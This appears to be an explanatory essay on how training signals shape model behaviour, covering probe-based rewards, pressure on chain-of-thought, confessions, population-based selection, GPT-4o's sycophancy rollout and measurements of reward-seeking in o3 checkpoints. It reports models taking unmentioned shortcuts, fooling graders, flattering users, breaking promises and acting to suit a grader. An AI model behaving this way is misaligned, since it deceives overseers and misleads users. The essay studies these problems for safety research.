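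To test whether the reward probes still worked after training, Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 corrections, first with the original model's activations and then with the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same. This is good evidence that the probes could still rank corrections, but it comes from one run of 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues say further optimisation might change the result.

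### The debate about training on internal signals

*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that any technique for interpreting a model eventually degrades under optimisation pressure. Some safety researchers want to save these techniques for testing finished models. If training has already used a probe, a good reading from it could mean that the model's behaviour improved or only that its activations changed.

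Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts part of this, agreeing that simply backpropagating through a probe makes the probe less effective instead of removing the behaviour. It also warns against a more selective kind of gradient blocking, in which developers remove the part of each update that points along an unwanted concept's direction in the activations. If the data favours the concept, the model eventually learns another way to express it. In the essay's example, a model learning mathematics from text written in pirate-speak still learns to talk like a pirate when developers remove the "pirate" directions from the gradient.

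To address the worry about testing, the essay proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, while a final test can use slower, more thorough ones. But it acknowledges that many tools share assumptions about how models represent information, so they could fail together. Regularly retraining a probe during training might also be riskier than keeping it fixed, since each new probe would put pressure on the information wherever it had moved.

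Other experiments with internal signals as rewards have gone badly. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a language model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, yet the model's performance collapsed when they added the probe's score to the reward.

A probe can fail as a reward even when the model's weights don't change. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, researchers chose among a robot's possible movements by how strongly they activated internal features associated with success. The chosen movements scored much higher on those features than random ones, but the robot didn't succeed more often. The features correlated with success but were a poor guide to achieving it, and neither a stop-gradient nor a frozen copy can fix that.

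### Training the answer but not the reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to use than activations because anyone can read it. If a model games a test, its reasoning may show this plainly. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), developers of the most advanced models avoid directly rewarding or penalising the style or content of the reasoning.

One way to keep pressure off the reasoning is to leave its tokens out of part of the loss. If a grader marks down answers for their tone, for example, the policy-gradient loss can include a switch m_t, which is 1 for answer tokens and 0 for reasoning tokens:

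−Σ_t m_t·sg(A)·log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

This stops the penalty from directly changing how likely each reasoning token is. The same method would work poorly for the correctness reward, because the model would get no direct credit for reasoning that led to a correct answer. Developers can instead give reasoning and answer tokens different advantages, so that correctness affects both and tone affects only the answer tokens.

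The penalty can still affect the reasoning in two ways. A language model uses its activations at earlier tokens when it writes later ones, so the gradient from the answer passes back through the activations at the reasoning tokens. A stop-gradient could block that path. Even with that path blocked, the model uses the same weights to write the reasoning and the answer, so a change to them can affect both.

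Suppose the log-odds that a model admits to a mistake are w + a in its reasoning and w + b in its answer, where w is shared and w, a and b all start at zero, so both rates are 50%. If training lowers the log-odds for the answer to −2, w and b each fall by 1. The rate of admission then falls to 12% in answers and 27% in reasoning, even though the loss included no reasoning tokens. The size of this effect in a real model depends on how much of its internal processing the reasoning and answers share.

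### Direct pressure on the reasoning

Google measured the effects of direct pressure in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words related to cheating became 61% less common, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

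Meanwhile, features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common, so the model wrote less about shortcuts while apparently taking more of them. If shortcuts increased at the same rate, every 100 at the start became 126, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46.

A simple calculation shows how letting a grader see the reasoning can have this effect. Suppose a solution earns 1 point for passing its tests and loses 1 point if the grader notices a shortcut. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time, and shortcuts always pass. The grader notices 90% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 20% of the shortcuts it doesn't mention.

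| Attempt | Average reward if the grader sees the reasoning | Average reward if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the grader sees the model's reasoning, training favours shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes this pressure to omit shortcuts, so people can still use the reasoning to find them. However, training still favours shortcuts, and the grader loses some ability to penalise them.

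Google's report also describes a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. The model mentioned cheating about as often at the end of that run as at the start, which supports the view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. If the run penalised shortcuts in the final solutions, the result also suggests that little of that pressure reached the reasoning through the shared weights, at least in a small run.

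Such protection depends on the training code doing what its developers intended. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that affected three of Anthropic's Claude models. The error exposed about 8% of their written reasoning, or chains of thought (CoT), to the reward function. Redwood Research argues that this significantly reduces confidence that the models' reasoning would reveal any intention to misbehave.

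### Rewarding an honest account separately

Developers can also train a model to report its own misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduces an early version of this idea. After answering, the model writes a confession stating whether it broke any instructions or took unintended shortcuts. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

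We can write the training loss with a separate constant advantage for each text:

−sg(A_answer)·log π(answer | x) − sg(A_confession)·log π(confession | x, answer)

If the model lost its reward for the answer by admitting a shortcut, it would get a higher reward for lying successfully than for telling the truth. With separate rewards, it can get 1 for an answer that used a shortcut and another 1 for admitting it. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to a tip line where a wrongdoer can collect a reward for turning itself in and also keep the proceeds.

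The confession's reward also doesn't reinforce the answer that came before it, so training doesn't favour misbehaving just to have something to confess.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a test in which the model had to write sentences of set lengths. It added word counts such as "(12)" to the sentences without counting properly, but admitted in its confession that the counts were wrong. In stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid the violation in only 4.4% of cases. During training against a weak judge, the model got better at fooling the judge with its answers, while its confessions became more accurate.

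That last result shows the two texts can develop differently even though the same weights produce both. The result also depends on the confession's grader. If a plausible denial were easier to produce than an accurate account and earned the same reward, training could teach the model to deny what it had done. A model may also fail to confess a mistake it hasn't recognised.

Confessions don't discourage shortcuts, because an answer that uses one keeps its reward. Developers who learn about a shortcut from a confession can fix the test or grader that rewarded it. If they lowered the answer's reward whenever its confession admitted a shortcut, training would push the model to stop admitting shortcuts.

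## Which incentives survive a stop-gradient?

A recommender trained on sampled rewards can learn to change its readers' tastes even though no derivative passes through the readers. Model selection can also favor this kind of influence, even when no update reinforces it. Developers often train several models and keep the one with the best results, which may come from a behavior the model picked up by chance. A stop-gradient can't prevent this, because it changes only the updates.

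### Selection by an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests of whether a training procedure reveals an incentive to influence future data. In both, a learner can do better later by doing worse now. Both are simple enough that a learner should easily act on the incentive if training reveals it.

In the supervised test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected squared error in the current round. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number every round adds about 0.25 to the error on that number and removes the error of 1 on the other, for a total of about 1.25.

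Gradient descent doesn't find this trick, for the reason Demski gave. The benefit comes a round later, and the distorted prediction gets no credit for it.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs the agent 1/2 now and earns it 1 in the next round:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
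| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. But the discount factor is zero, so training is meant to count only the current reward, which is always higher for defecting. The agent therefore passes the test if it defects. If it cooperates, it is giving up current reward for future reward, which training is meant to ignore.

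Plain gradient training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the step size. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, including their weights. Large populations often failed both tests, although each learner still followed the same short-sighted updates. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to sacrifice present performance, and frequent selection gives that learner more chances to be copied.

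Population-based training failed even when it compared the learners after every step, which made its horizon no longer than theirs. This happened because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is now getting the benefit. For example, if a learner among cooperators switches to defecting, it gets 1/2 in the first round. After that it gets −1/2, because it defected in the round before, while the cooperators still get 0.

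To separate this effect from looking ahead, Krueger and colleagues tried an outer loop that used policy gradients to maximise the total reward over one or more steps. It failed only when it counted more than one. They also tried Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount factor of zero, so that it averaged the rewards that followed each action. It failed in 10 of 30 runs.

In those runs, an agent that tried defecting got a reward of 1/2 once and could switch to defecting. It then got −1/2 in each round until the average for defecting fell below the average for cooperating, and it switched back. Both averages stayed near −0.07, and the agent mostly cooperated. In the other runs, it settled on defecting, with averages of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The failures happened only when the agent started in a cooperative state with one bad result from defecting in its memory,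 but they persisted when the runs lasted 50,000 rounds instead of 3,000. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore its influence on the next state.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. In the dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the reward of 1 now goes to whichever learner takes its place. Because cooperation helps a rival, selection works against it. With context swapping, all the Q-learning runs passed, and population-based training behaved almost like plain training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

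### From the tests to real users

Context swapping didn't work in the simulated news site that Farquhar and colleagues later reused for their path-specific objective. In the original experiment, 20 recommenders learned to predict clicks, and population-based training compared their accuracy every ten steps. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without it, using the same random seeds. Population-based training made accuracy rise faster, but it also sped up changes in who used the site and what they wanted to read. Readers' interests ended up further from where they began.

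Accurate recommenders might change readers more even without selection, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Recommenders under selection caused more change than the others above 60% accuracy, but less at low accuracy. Apparently only fairly good recommenders could exploit the incentive. The results held for other settings as long as the audience started out evenly mixed and its make-up changed faster than its interests.

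Swapping recommenders between copies of the site did not significantly affect these changes. The copies' readers become different over time, so a recommender that moves has to predict an audience it hasn't learned about. Without population-based training, swapping mainly hindered learning. The same difficulty would arise with real audiences, which differ from the start.

Choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) or a step size by its results with real users is the same kind of selection. Suppose developers use a stop-gradient to train the forecaster whose announcement p gives an event the probability 0.2 + 0.5p. They save one checkpoint early, at p = 0.3, and another at the honest forecast of 0.4. Once published, the early forecast has an average squared error of 0.23 and the honest one has 0.24, so developers who choose by deployed results pick the false forecast. On events that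 have a 40% chance whatever anyone announces, the honest forecast has the lower error.

One way to detect the problem is to score the candidates on cases they can't affect and see whether the ranking changes. A change in ranking isn't proof, since the two sets of cases may differ in other ways. Another check is to repeat the training without selection, as in the news site example, and compare how much the users change with and without it.

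Developers can rely heavily on results from deployment when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It finished the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

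The model probably learned to flatter through training rather than selection. The update's training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model then did well in the A/B test. Choosing it for launch was also a single selection decision, whereas population-based training makes many. But the new reward and the A/B test both relied on users' immediate approval, so both encouraged flattery and the test added little protection against it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

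### Does a model come to seek its reward?

Reinforcement and selection act on what a model does, and the same behaviour can have different causes. A language model doesn't normally see the grader's score during training, but it could still learn to work out what the grader rewards and aim for that.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward is unlikely to become an agent's main aim. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. At that moment the robot is probably processing information about trash, bins and its own movements, and the update strengthens those computations. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The robot has not thought about the button, so training has no such thoughts to strengthen.

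Training favours agents that get more reward, but Turner points out that this favours wanting anything that always accompanies reward as much as wanting reward itself. If a robot is rewarded exactly when it bins some trash, a robot that wants binned trash will earn as much as one that wants reward. If the robot that wants binned trash later discovers a button that gives it reward, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of collecting trash. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that it explores every option. They don't apply to people, who don't all end up seeking out the most rewarding drug.

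Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that once a model understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour reward-seeking over time. Christiano thought that limited exploration could prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly, an extremely strong condition. Steven Byrnes answered that reward and task completion may coincide in an agent's early experience. An agent that has learned to want completed tasks might then deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible where small mismatches are everywhere. For instance, a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by thinking about what the rater will like.

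A model can earn reward by doing the task as intended or by doing whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Training favours whichever earns reward more often. Suppose that doing the task as intended earns the reward in 95% of episodes. If the model's predictions are right 90% of the time, training favours doing the task as intended, but if they are right 99% of the time, it favours following the predictions. The incentive can therefore reverse as a model becomes more capable, even if the grader stays the same.

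Turner conceded that, with a broad range of training tasks, every task might reinforce thoughts about reward, while each specialised habit is reinforced only by its own task. Turner also left open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model, whose training data already includes text about graders and rewards. Both conditions hold for current language models, so the essay's conclusion is weaker for them than for the robot.

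Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to fit both sides of the dispute into one account. They expect a pattern in a model's thinking to gain influence if it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. A model could earn maximal reward because it wants reward, because it has a long-term goal and must get through training to pursue it, or because it has many narrower habits that happen to produce the right behaviour together. These motivations can't be distinguished by training scores. Which one emerges also depends on the habits the model starts with and on what training explores, which is never every possibility.

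Testing before release adds another round of selection, which works against models that openly chase reward. Developers can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call honest tests, in which they credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept, but a well-behaved model would refuse, and so should a model that wants influence after release, to avoid giving itself away. Such tests could therefore leave developers with well-behaved models or with the models that are best at hiding their aims.

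### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured it by changing those beliefs and observing the effect on the model's behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented articles, memos and textbooks that present a grader's preference as a fact. Stating the preference in the prompt works badly, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. Each set had about 4,600 documents, and none showed an AI acting on the preference, since the model might then just imitate that behaviour.

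A belief about the grader can spread to other people. A model that learns that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code may infer that users like them too, and use them to please the users. Each experiment therefore gives the grader and a rival opposite preferences, and trains a second copy of the model with the preferences exchanged:

grader gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers double and users prefer single) − (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers single and users prefer double)

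If the two rates are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run intended to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. They used three aspects of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The grader's advantage over each of the other authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints, on average over 14 coding evaluations, while the gaps between the others changed much less. The growth was clear in two of the four main evaluations and uncertain in the other two.

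The stable gaps suggest that o3 did not just become more responsive to authority in general. They don't rule out that later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it absorbed them. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others separately, and concluded that none accounted for the rise.

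A further experiment concerned honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't finish its coding task without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
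|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one in a test where it could falsify regulatory reports. The 9% is as worrying as the 87%, because a late checkpoint that believed the grader rewarded honesty would look honest in an ordinary test, and we would learn little from that about how it behaves when it believes otherwise.

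Two checks support the method. Redwood Research had separately trained two open models to cheat on programming tests. That training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5 when the models chose between two ways of writing loops. Højmark and colleagues also trained models to please one chosen authority, and the method usually identified which one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations. Højmark's team attributes this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

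The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents could have changed the models in other ways, and the models didn't always recall the documents when they were relevant. A small gap might therefore mean only that the method failed. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make it work reliably. A future model might also notice that someone had implanted the belief.

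The study doesn't settle the dispute over whether models seek reward, partly because the two sides define reward-seeking differently. Turner defines a reward optimiser as a model that reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. The o3 checkpoint that broke its promise got both, so its behaviour doesn't show which it would choose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, includes an example closer to Turner's definition. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. This is only one example, though, and the study's definition deliberately covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it for some further purpose. The evidence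 does show that a grader can come to strongly influence a model's decisions without any gradient passing through the grader.

Reading a model's reasoning would miss some reward-seeking. In evaluations that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to suit it in 39–42%. Activations can provide further evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from those that are harder. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the model was using that representation.

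### Influence that nothing reinforces

A model can influence people or its own targets even if neither training nor selection favours it. Krueger and colleagues cite a system that learned from hospital records to predict the risk from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower-risk because they had done well in the past, when doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that gave them less care because of this prediction would harm them, even though the records were fixed and nothing rewarded the model for changing anyone's treatment.

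Shared weights can have similar side effects during training. In SDPO, for example, the teacher changed along with the student. Comparing the current model's outputs with those of a frozen copy would reveal such changes.

Accidental influence on people is harder to find, because changing the reward or the selection rule may not change it. Developers have to measure the effect and compare it with what would have happened anyway. A news site could compare three groups of readers: those shown random articles, those shown articles chosen by an ordinary recommender, and those shown articles chosen by a recommender that has also won a competition against others. A difference between the first two groups would show the recommender's influence, whatever its cause. If the two recommenders were equally accurate, a further difference in the third group would suggest that selection caused it.

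Developers could also penalise any change in readers' interests, but this creates a new incentive to keep those interests fixed. Krueger and colleagues often prefer no incentive in either direction, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. Some unwanted changes will still happen with this approach.

| Route | Does a stop-gradient block it? | How to look for it |
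|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient | Yes, on the path where it sits | Compare the update with the measured slope of the loss |
| Shared weights | No | Compare the blocked quantity with its value in a frozen copy |
| Sampled reward | No | Recompute the reward with the effect of the influence removed |
| Outer loop | No | Train without selection, or score models on cases they can't affect |
| Learned aims | No | Change the model's beliefs about the grader and compare its behaviour |
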